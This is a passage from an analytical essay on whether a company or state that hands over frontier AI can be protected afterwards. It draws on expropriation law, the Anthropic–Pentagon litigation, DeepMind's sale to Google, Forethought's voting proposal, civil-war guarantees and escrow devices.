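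The government might also order the company to stop building and pay it nothing. In 1942 it ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not a taking. An order to stop training models would look fairly similar, especially if the government could point to a danger to the public. Taxes don't require compensation either. During the Second World War the United States taxed what it classed as excess profits at rates of up to 95 per cent.

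### The Defense Production Act

A government may be able to use a company's AI without seizing it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing power. The company gets paid, and the act protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays to fill the government's. In 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

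No court has decided whether the act could force a company to supply a model on terms it rejects. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A company could argue that its restrictions on use are part of those terms, or that a model without safeguards is a product it has never made. The government could reply that the rules protect terms about price and delivery, and were not meant to let a supplier limit lawful military operations.

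The original act also allowed the president to requisition property outright, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. It could bring it back.

### The obsolescing bargain

Foreign investors face this problem. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between a multinational company and its host country. Before a mining company invests, the host country needs its money and expertise, and neither side knows how much the mine will produce, so the host offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take it away. The risk that justified the generous terms has passed, and local engineers have learned to do much of the work. The host then demands a larger share, and the company usually agrees, because a smaller share of a working mine is better than none.

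In 1971 Chile nationalised its large copper mines, which the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott had developed. President Salvador Allende's government deducted $774 million of "excess profits" from the compensation. For the biggest mines, the deduction was larger than the value Chile put on them, so Chile owed the companies nothing for those mines. A company that is promised compensation can therefore receive no payment if the valuation is disputed.

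A company that hands over model weights would probably lose its leverage faster than the American mining companies did in Chile. Chile needed decades to train enough people to run its mines without the Americans. A government with a copy of the weights and enough chips could run the model the same day, and the company could not stop it by withdrawing its staff.

Vernon's pattern, however, fits mining and oil better than industries in which the technology keeps changing. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of American manufacturing companies in developing countries did not find the same built-in decline in their bargaining power. A mine produces copper for decades, but an AI model is out of date within a year or so, and a government that copies one model still needs the next. It therefore has a reason to treat the company well, and a company that keeps its laboratory keeps some leverage. A full handover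 would remove that leverage, because the company would also transfer its training methods and its right to build new models.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

When the recipient is another company, courts can enforce contracts between the two. Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computing power. According to press reports at the time, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and the founders later said the terms also ruled out military use of their technology.

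The founders may have obtained much more than that. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the Economist's magazine *1843*, Hal Hodson reported that the parties had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) that DeepMind built. Neither company has published the agreement or named the board's members. Journalists who have covered the company say the board met once, in 2015.

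DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) reported that DeepMind's founders had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, and a board mostly of senior Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work. By then DeepMind had depended on Google's money for seven years. Google had waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019 alone.

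It is hard to say whether Google broke its word, since outsiders have never seen the exact promise and DeepMind's founders did not sue. The founders also kept their influence, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, has run Google's combined AI laboratory since 2023. But he does so as a Google employee, and there is no public evidence that the body meant to control DeepMind's most powerful AI ever controlled anything. In February 2025 Google also removed from its published AI principles a separate pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

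DeepMind's founders could have strengthened their position by publishing the agreement and naming the board, so that others could see if it stopped meeting. They could also have given someone outside Google the right to sue. A private contract protects a former leader only if someone with that right is willing to use it, and here the people who had it worked for Google.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

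In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Under this clause OpenAI would help a project that was ahead of it, so it would not quite be a leader handing over its lead. But it would still give up its chance to build the next system, and it would have to trust the project it helped.

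The Charter does not mention any protection for OpenAI in return, such as a share of the profits, a vote on how the other project used its AI, or access to the results. It also does not specify who would decide that the other project was safe enough, whether a government project would count, or whether assisting means lending researchers or handing over weights and data centres. These omissions made some sense in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to protect. Its business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and its shareholders, including Microsoft, would presumably want to know what they would get in return.

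Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to stop competing can be accused of collusion. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of how far competition law allows AI companies to cooperate on safety, examines the OpenAI clause. A government that wanted companies to merge their projects might have to grant an exemption, which it could later withdraw.

OpenAI is not known to have applied the clause to anyone. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, just after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Information reported that the board approached Anthropic about a merger and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. Nothing suggests that the board was relying on the Charter. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. A company's staff may be its strongest remaining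 threat after a handover, but only they can carry out that threat, and they might prefer to work for the recipient.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute that began in 2026, though it involved no handover, shows how much American courts protect an AI company when the government turns against it. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 and wanted to continue, but it refused some of the government's terms.

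The most detailed primary document is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

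On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

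The department argued that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that he meant its leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call them if it needed an exception to the restrictions. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement by a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to its keeping control over lawful military uses of a system on which a mission depends.

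Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It had told the department that it did not object to the operation in question and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government then shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

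This evidence is directly relevant to a handover because once Anthropic had delivered a model, its restrictions existed only in a contract, and the department could have ignored them without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic's only remaining leverage was its ability to withhold or change the next model, and the government treated that ability as the danger.

Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply chain risks. But her ruling covered only one of the two laws, and it left the department free to choose another supplier.

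Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately, in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

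The law before Judge Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other law refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The D.C. majority decided that the second law does not require hostile intent and that the department's failure to follow the required procedures beforehand was harmless. The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

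The two courts also disagreed, on largely the same record, about whether the government was punishing Anthropic. Judge Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. majority thought it was reacting to the refusal of a contract term. This kind of disagreement would be a serious problem for any promise not to punish a former leader, because a government can usually describe a punishment as a security measure or a purchasing decision.

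Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that "the government only had to win once". Even so, Judge Lin's orders have blocked the most damaging measure, a ban on all business with military contractors, since March. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The surviving designation is narrower, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let the government use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

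Anthropic's next model may have helped it more than its lawyers did. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei met senior White House officials. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. Government agencies seem to have been seeking Anthropic's newest technology while other officials were defending the company's exclusion in court. This fits Kobrin's finding about companies that keep innovating. A company that had handed over its laboratory would have had no new model to offer.

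Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force while the request is pending.

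### Shareholders as protection

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way of governing AI that depends on solving part of this problem. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy their shares. The host government would still regulate the companies. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would share in its gains, so they would have less reason to fear its success or race against it.

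But nobody will pay much for a share that the host government may confiscate. Bostrom therefore makes reducing the risk of expropriation one of the model's basic conditions, along with wide international ownership and stronger corporate governance. Wide ownership might itself deter the government from breaking its promise, because seizing the company would also mean taking property from pension funds and governments abroad, which could retaliate.

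Kennecott tried something similar in Chile in the 1960s. It sold the Chilean state a majority of its mine and borrowed heavily to expand it, with a Chilean guarantee. It also sold future copper to customers in Europe and Asia, and sold foreign banks the right to collect those customers' payments. These arrangements were meant to ensure that anyone who expropriated Kennecott would upset customers, lenders and governments on three continents. Chile nationalised the mine anyway. After Kennecott went to court in New York, however, Chile agreed to pay the debt it had guaranteed, so the precautions saved Kennecott some money.

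One objection to Bostrom's model is that foreign shareholders can threaten the United States far less than American companies and banks could threaten Chile. The power shift problem would weaken the threat further, since AI could make the host government more tempted to seize the company and better able to withstand sanctions. Even without seizing shares, the government could forbid the company to sell its best models abroad.

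Investors currently seem willing to take the risk. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force, and that its shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. This is only weak evidence that investors trust the government, because the designation threatens the company's military sales rather than its ownership, and shareholders can sell whenever they become nervous.

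Other critics object to the protection itself because they think that the founders and early investors of AI companies have increased the danger to everyone, and that a rule against expropriation would reward them for it. Bostrom answers that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still add higher tax brackets for the very largest fortunes. He would rule out only rates approaching 100 per cent, which he regards as confiscation. A government could therefore take a large part of a company's gains without breaking the promise.

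## Can votes, stages and outside guarantors protect the former leader?

A leading state that hands its AI to an international body has no court that could make the body pay compensation, so its protection has to come from the treaty or from other states. Negotiators could offer it votes on the council, a handover in stages, a right to withdraw, an outside guarantor, or penalties fixed in advance. Each of these helps only if it increases what the leader could still secure by itself or what the recipient would lose by breaking its word, because the recipient can credibly promise at most the sum of the two. In the running example, the leader has 60 without a handover and could secure 30 by itself after one, so the recipient must stand to lose at least 30 for a promise of 60 to be credible. The protection also has to keep working after AI has made the recipient much stronger.

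### Votes and vetoes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes voting rules specific enough to test. Forethought, a research organisation, models the plan on Intelsat and presents it as work in progress. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training very large models of their own unless the project approved.

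The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes would be allocated in proportion to shares, except that companies would have no votes.

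A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, while major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model or release its weights, how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty. The main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in the appendix does not.

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone and block any major one. It could therefore veto most forms of the three harms. The council could not cut the American share of the profits without amending the treaty, and it would need two-thirds of the votes to enforce a penalty. A decision to deploy a model to only some members would presumably count as major too.

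A veto is less useful when the harm comes from doing nothing. The other shareholders have 48 per cent, so they could block the deployment of a model that American forces wanted for defence. If the founders' condition applied, any four of the smaller founders could do the same, although all eight together hold only 15 per cent. The United States would then lack a model it needed, and its veto could not force the deployment.

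A leader with fewer votes would be less safe. With a fifth of the votes, it could not block any decision alone under a two-thirds rule. With 40 votes out of 100, it would have a veto, but only until the council gave 20 new votes to new members. It would then have 40 out of 120, leaving the others with exactly the two-thirds they need. Forethought avoids this by fixing the percentages, which only an amendment could change. Its rules might give the United States more power than Forethought intends. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the council counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

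All of this assumes the council obeys its own rules. A majority that ignored an American veto would still have the models, so the veto deters it only if ignoring the veto would have serious consequences. Staff might refuse an unlawful order, and member governments might fear that the majority would ignore their votes next. The United States could also act by itself, since half the project's computing power would be on its territory and American companies would probably do the development work. This residual power makes a veto much stronger. Forethought worries more about the opposite danger, that the United States would seize the project, and proposes technical devices to let the other founders prevent it. The better those devices work, the more the United States has to rely on its votes.

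### When the interim terms expire

The members would have to replace Forethought's terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AI had reached that point, and its finding would start the five-year limit on the American share.

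The United States accepted a similar renegotiation of Intelsat because its lead was fading anyway, but under Forethought's plan the renegotiation would probably come after the project had built the most powerful technology in the world.

The United States' protection at that point depends on what happens if the members cannot agree on new terms, and the draft treaty has no rule for this. If the old terms stay in force until two-thirds of the votes approve new ones, the United States can refuse anything worse than it has. If they lapse, it has to bargain with whatever power it has then. It would have data centres, an army and a large economy, but the project would own the models and the research behind them. The missing rule may therefore matter more than whether the American share is 52 per cent or 45. A leader would want the old terms to continue by default, but the other members would object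 that this lets it prolong supposedly temporary terms forever.

For the leader, the end of a treaty that only limits training is much safer than the end of a handover agreement. Finke recommends a five-year term for such a treaty, after which the parties could extend it for two more years or end it. If it ended, each signatory would still have its laboratories and could go back to work. When the terms of a handover lapse, the recipient still has what the leader handed over.

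The settlement that ended the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows how a group can lose its protections after they expire. The 1979 Lancaster House constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites, who were about 3 per cent of the population, and protected those seats for seven years. For ten years, it also largely limited the government to buying farmland from willing sellers. Robert Mugabe's government mostly kept to these terms while they lasted. Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987. The restrictions on land expired in 1990, and from 2000 the government seized most white-owned commercial farms, usually without paying for the land.

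The whites had a weak moral claim to so much land, since colonial governments had reserved much of the best of it for them. But the timing should worry a leader in AI, because the promises held until they expired, and by then the whites had lost most of the power they had during the negotiations.

### The ability to rebuild

In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the political scientist William Spaniel studies deals in which one state makes concessions to persuade another not to build nuclear weapons. These deals resemble a handover because the state that accepts the concessions has to trust that they will continue. Spaniel explains that such deals can be credible. But a state that expects to lose the ability to build the weapons also expects its rival to stop the concessions "once proliferation is no longer an option", so it may build them while it still can.

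*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models bargaining that goes on indefinitely. A state gets no concessions if its rival can credibly threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, or if the weapons would cost more than they are worth. In other cases, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the state accepts. The rival keeps making these concessions because the state would otherwise start building, and both sides would lose the savings from avoiding that expense.

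A former leader in AI could likewise give the recipient a reason to keep its promise if it kept the ability to rebuild. If the former leader could regain all of its original 60 by using up 10, its residual power would be 50, and the recipient would keep its promise if breaking it meant losing only 10. If rebuilding would bring back only 45 and use up 15, the former leader's residual power would be 30, and the recipient would again have to stand to lose 30.

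However, a former leader could end up like the states that get nothing. It could not credibly threaten to catch up if doing so would take many years and most of its national income, or if the recipient could destroy its new data centres before they were finished. This seems a real danger when the recipient has the strongest AI, especially if the former leader has no nuclear weapons. Spaniel also finds that states can sometimes gain by making it more expensive for themselves to build nuclear weapons, so the fastest route back to the frontier may not be the safest for a former leader.

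Idle AI laboratories also fall behind faster than idle nuclear ones, because the frontier of AI keeps moving. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on how the United States might use the gains from AI to win agreements, suggests that a country could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the other side cheated. This would work for a few months, but then engineers would leave, chips would age, and the laboratory would have to do some research to remain a threat.

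### Handing over in stages

Civil wars suggest that a handover in stages may not protect the leader, even though the leader can stop partway if the recipient misbehaves. Rebels who make peace usually have to disband their army or merge it with the government's, after which they can no longer enforce the terms. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that disarming in stages only postpones this. However gradual the plan, one side eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and the other only has to wait until then. A plan that is 95 per cent safe may also look unacceptable to people who would die in the other 5 per cent of cases.

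The same difficulty appears in the running example. Suppose the leader hands over copies of its weights, then its data centres, and finally its laboratories and the right to build. Its residual power falls from 60 to 50, 40 and then 30. The recipient would lose 15 by breaking its word at any stage, so it can credibly promise at most 65 after the first stage, 55 after the second and 45 after the third. The leader needs 60, so it should stop after handing over the weights.

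The leader cannot deter cheating after the second stage by threatening to withhold the third. The recipient can work out that the leader will never take the third stage, since nothing would then be left to withhold, so it loses nothing by cheating after the second. If the recipient did expect a third stage, and that stage were worth 10 to it, the largest credible promise after the second would rise from 55 to 65. Because the leader foresees that the recipient won't expect one, it stops after the first stage.

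In practice, neither side would know these numbers, and a recipient that was unsure whether the leader would continue the handover might behave well for longer. Stages also limit the damage from honest mistakes, such as a badly drafted clause or weak security at the new data centres. But stages are more useful for finding out how much control a leader can safely give up than for making it safe to give up all of it.

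### The right to withdraw

A right to withdraw is of little use to a former leader that cannot rebuild its AI capability. If it can rebuild, a withdrawal clause makes doing so easier to justify. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The convention also lets a state suspend its obligations after a serious breach by another party, but the recipient would probably deny that it had committed one. A withdrawal clause gives third countries less reason to treat the former leader as a lawbreaker or to join sanctions against it.

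Many arms treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether it was valid. A treaty on AI could reduce such disputes by listing the events that entitle the former leader to leave, such as a cut in its share of the revenue or a refusal to give it a model that other members have.

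Finke recommends omitting the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because the clause mainly exists to let signatories respond to an outsider. A former leader needs protection from the recipient, so it would want the clause even if every country had joined.

Finke's four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers compared. It would also work differently under a handover, because the recipient could use the time to prepare sanctions or an attack, while the former leader could do much less with it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. If the leader could only start building after the notice period, it could not train a model there for 16 months, more than twice the American lead of about seven months. The leader would do better to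 have the recipient's data centres on its own soil, with a right to take them over on the day it leaves.

Drafters should also be careful about which treaty they copy. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when the notice ends remains bound until the war is over. In a treaty on AI, that rule would keep a former leader bound while the recipient was attacking it.

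### What outside guarantors have achieved

If the former leader cannot enforce the promise, another state might enforce it. The best-known evidence comes from Walter, who studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Walter defined an outside guarantee as a foreign power's promise to protect both sides while they carried out their agreement, and counted a settlement as successful if it lasted at least five years.

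| | Civil wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Formal negotiations, no guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No formal negotiations, no guarantee | 24 | 0 |

The two successes without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter explains that neither war was fought mainly by organised armies loyal to one side, so peace did not require anyone to give up such an army. Neither mediators alone nor ethnic divisions between the two sides made much difference. In *Committing to Peace*, a later book on civil wars from 1940 to 1992, Walter again concludes that the two sides rarely reach and carry out a settlement without active outside intervention.

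Guarantors may choose wars that are about to end anyway. Walter mainly answers this by comparing only the 17 wars in which the two sides negotiated, where guarantees still predict success. Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Rhodesia, said British and Commonwealth troops were vital in the camps where his fighters assembled because they prevented the Rhodesian army from attacking. But six guarantees is a small sample. Walter also counted a large foreign army as a guarantor if it brought peace to a country at war, which makes it less surprising that the strongest guarantees never failed.

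The study also measures whether the war resumed, but a promise can be broken without a war. Walter counts Zimbabwe as a success, although white Zimbabweans later lost their reserved seats and most of their farms. The 1972 settlement in Sudan gave the south its own regional government and half of the posts in the army's southern command. Its guarantor, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, personally promised to protect the rebels, but soldiers overthrew him in 1974. The settlement had already passed the five-year test when Sudan's president broke up the southern region in 1983 and the civil war began again.

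### Who could restrain the strongest AI?

Walter sets three conditions for a credible guarantor. It must have its own interest in upholding the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a way to show it is ready to act, such as troops stationed where fighting would start.

The condition about force is the hardest to meet against a body that controls the strongest AI. If that AI gives the body a decisive advantage, no state can meet the condition. If it doesn't, a nuclear power outside the body might, but few would believe that it would risk nuclear war on another country's behalf. A state that kept AI strong enough to restrain the body would be a leader in AI, and the other members would be back in the race that the handover was meant to end.

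Suppliers could punish the recipient without fighting, by refusing to sell it chips or the machines that print them. But under Forethought's plan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be founders of the project, and so part of the recipient. Forethought suggests leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, but Taiwan depends on American protection and would find it hard to act against any project that included the United States. Suppliers might be better guarantors for a different leader or project, though they would still lose influence once the recipient could make its own chips.

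The recipient could also pay a guarantor not to enforce the promise. In the running example, a recipient that promised the former leader 70 and gave it only 30 would gain 40. It could pay the guarantor 15 and still be 25 better off. A reliable guarantor would have to value the promise at more than 40, the most the recipient would offer. A second state that had handed over its AI might care that much, because the recipient could treat it the same way next, but it would also be too weak to enforce the promise.

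Civil-war guarantors have an easier job than a guarantor of an AI handover would, because the greatest danger passes. The 1,200 Commonwealth troops in Zimbabwe only had to stay until the new government took over, by which time Mugabe's side controlled the state. A leader that hands over its AI becomes more vulnerable as the recipient's systems improve, so its guarantor could never safely leave and would have to grow stronger at the same rate as the recipient.

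### Public pledges

A recipient might try to reassure the leader by publicly pledging to keep its promise, which would make breaking it embarrassing and perhaps politically damaging. International relations scholars call this tying hands. Patell and Guest use a simple game to analyse it for American promises to rivals. A state that may be restrained or aggressive makes a pledge, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state acquires a decisive advantage. An aggressive state then gains from using the advantage but incurs a penalty for breaking its pledge.

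If the penalty is at least as large as the gain, both kinds of state make and keep the pledge. The rival never learns which kind it is facing, but it doesn't need to. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive state will still make the pledge, avoid the attack and break its word later. So the rival can learn almost nothing about the state's intentions from the pledge alone.

The same holds for a recipient. In the running example, a recipient that promises the leader 70 and keeps its word gets 30, compared with 20 if there is no handover. Even a hostile council that expected a penalty to force it to keep the promise would want to sign, and one that planned to cheat would want to sign even more. The leader therefore cannot learn much from the council's willingness to sign and has to judge the size of the penalty instead.

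The penalty for breaking a public pledge would depend on who is watching. A council would have even less to fear from voters than an American president who had deceived an adversary, because nobody elects it directly and the citizens of its member states would receive the money it took from the former leader. A few members that had been allies of the former leader might object. Patell and Guest think even a state with overwhelming power would suffer some damage to its reputation, and that it might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling by force, but they doubt that this would be enough.

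A treaty could make it harder to break a pledge quietly. Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, that the United States could give Congress more say before a first strike and restrict secret weapons programmes. A recipient could publish every vote on the former leader's rights, or require its members' parliaments to approve any change to them. This would slow changes down and give the former leader time to object.

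But drafters have trouble foreseeing what AI will make possible. A war powers bill that Congress considered in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a strike with AI-derived weapons might take less than a week and involve no soldiers. The recipient might just as easily evade a clause that protects the former leader's access to models by keeping the access open but making the models too slow to use.

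### Deposits and automatic penalties

The recipient could instead give something valuable to a third party to hold in escrow, and lose it by breaking the promise. Unlike a pledge, escrow does not depend on anyone being indignant about a broken promise. In the running example, a deposit worth 30 to the recipient would be enough to secure a promise of 60.

Patell and Guest see three main difficulties with the deposit. If the recipient gets it back on a fixed date, it can cheat the day after. The deposit also has to stay large enough to matter as AI makes the recipient richer. They suggest it could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A powerful recipient might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could threaten to destroy it, so the recipient would have to strike the holder and the former leader at the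 same time.

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to use chips as the deposit. The state making the promise would keep its chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If that state broke its word, the host could seize the chips. A recipient could do this by keeping part of its computing power on the former leader's territory. Forethought's rule placing half of its project in the United States would have this effect, although Forethought justifies the rule mainly by cheaper electricity and the need to attract the Americans. The deposit would have to include the newest chips, since old ones would soon be worth little to the recipient.

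The parties could also make punishment the default. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to ensure the penalty but not to block it. Britain, France and Germany invoked the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid, so the automatic rule restored the UN sanctions but did not ensure that every state would comply with them.

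A former leader could hold a similar trigger. If the leader reported a broken promise, members would have to suspend payments to the project, or governments would have to stop selling chips to it, until a vote with the leader's consent lifted the measure. The leader would not need a majority to act against the body it accused. But it could also make a false report to extract more money, so the other members would probably demand a judge who could overrule it. They would then have to agree on a judge whom the recipient could not intimidate.

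Patell and Guest write that a single measure would probably not be enough, but that several together might be. Combining them works only if they fail for different reasons. A fine, a deposit of money and trade sanctions all become weaker as the recipient grows richer, so a leader protected by all three could lose them all at once.

### The cost of protecting the leader

The protections that best survive a shift in power are those that leave the leader with the most power. Similarly, Walter found that civil-war treaties with weak outside guarantors gave each side more power, such as seats in government and units in the army, while treaties with vague political terms needed the strongest foreign forces. If no outsider can guarantee a handover of AI, the leader will have to keep more power for itself. Votes may not be the most important power to keep. Mugabe said in 1977 that he would rather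 control the army and leave every seat in parliament to his opponent, Ian Smith, than have a majority while Smith controlled the army.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefits, such as money or monitored access to models, from power, such as deciding how to use the best ones. It argues that a country giving up something as important as its AI programme may need power in return, because it would otherwise worry that the other side could defect. It adds that the distinction is blurred, since even money becomes a form of power if there is enough of it and nobody can take it back. A leader worried about the reverse commitment problem would want a payment that is large and cannot be taken back.

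Letting the former leader keep more power would give its rivals reason to worry again. Suppose they will accept a handover only if the leader's residual power, meaning what it can secure by itself afterwards, is at most 45, because above that it could still threaten them. The leader needs its residual power and the recipient's loss from cheating to add up to at least 60. If that loss is 20, residual power between 40 and 45 satisfies both sides. If growth later reduces the loss to 10, the leader needs at least 50 but the rivals still allow only 45, so no arrangement satisfies both. A treaty that everyone accepts at signing could therefore become unacceptable to one side later, even if nobody's aims have changed.

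Forethought's plan gives more weight to protecting the leader. The United States would keep its majority of the votes and half of the computing power, and Forethought itself says the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance. But the United States would give up the right to make the most important decisions alone, such as when to deploy a model, which would be a real gain for its allies. China could join the project, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept that. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself. China would be asked to give up its own frontier AI in return for promises from a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

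## Can hardware and AI systems enforce the promise?

Votes and outside guarantors protect a former leader only while people choose to honour the treaty or enforce it. Machines might remove that choice. If the recipient's chips would not run a model without the former leader's approval, a hostile majority on the council could not use the model, whatever resolutions it passed. This is probably the best reply to the argument that the recipient cannot make a credible promise.

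Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it very difficult or impossible to break a promise later. Like most proposals for such devices, theirs aims to restrain the country that is ahead. After handing over control, that country would need the same devices to restrain the recipient.

### Dividing the weights

Under Forethought's plan, the project would, if technically feasible, encrypt its models' weights and give each of the nine founders a part. The weights would stay locked unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to open them.

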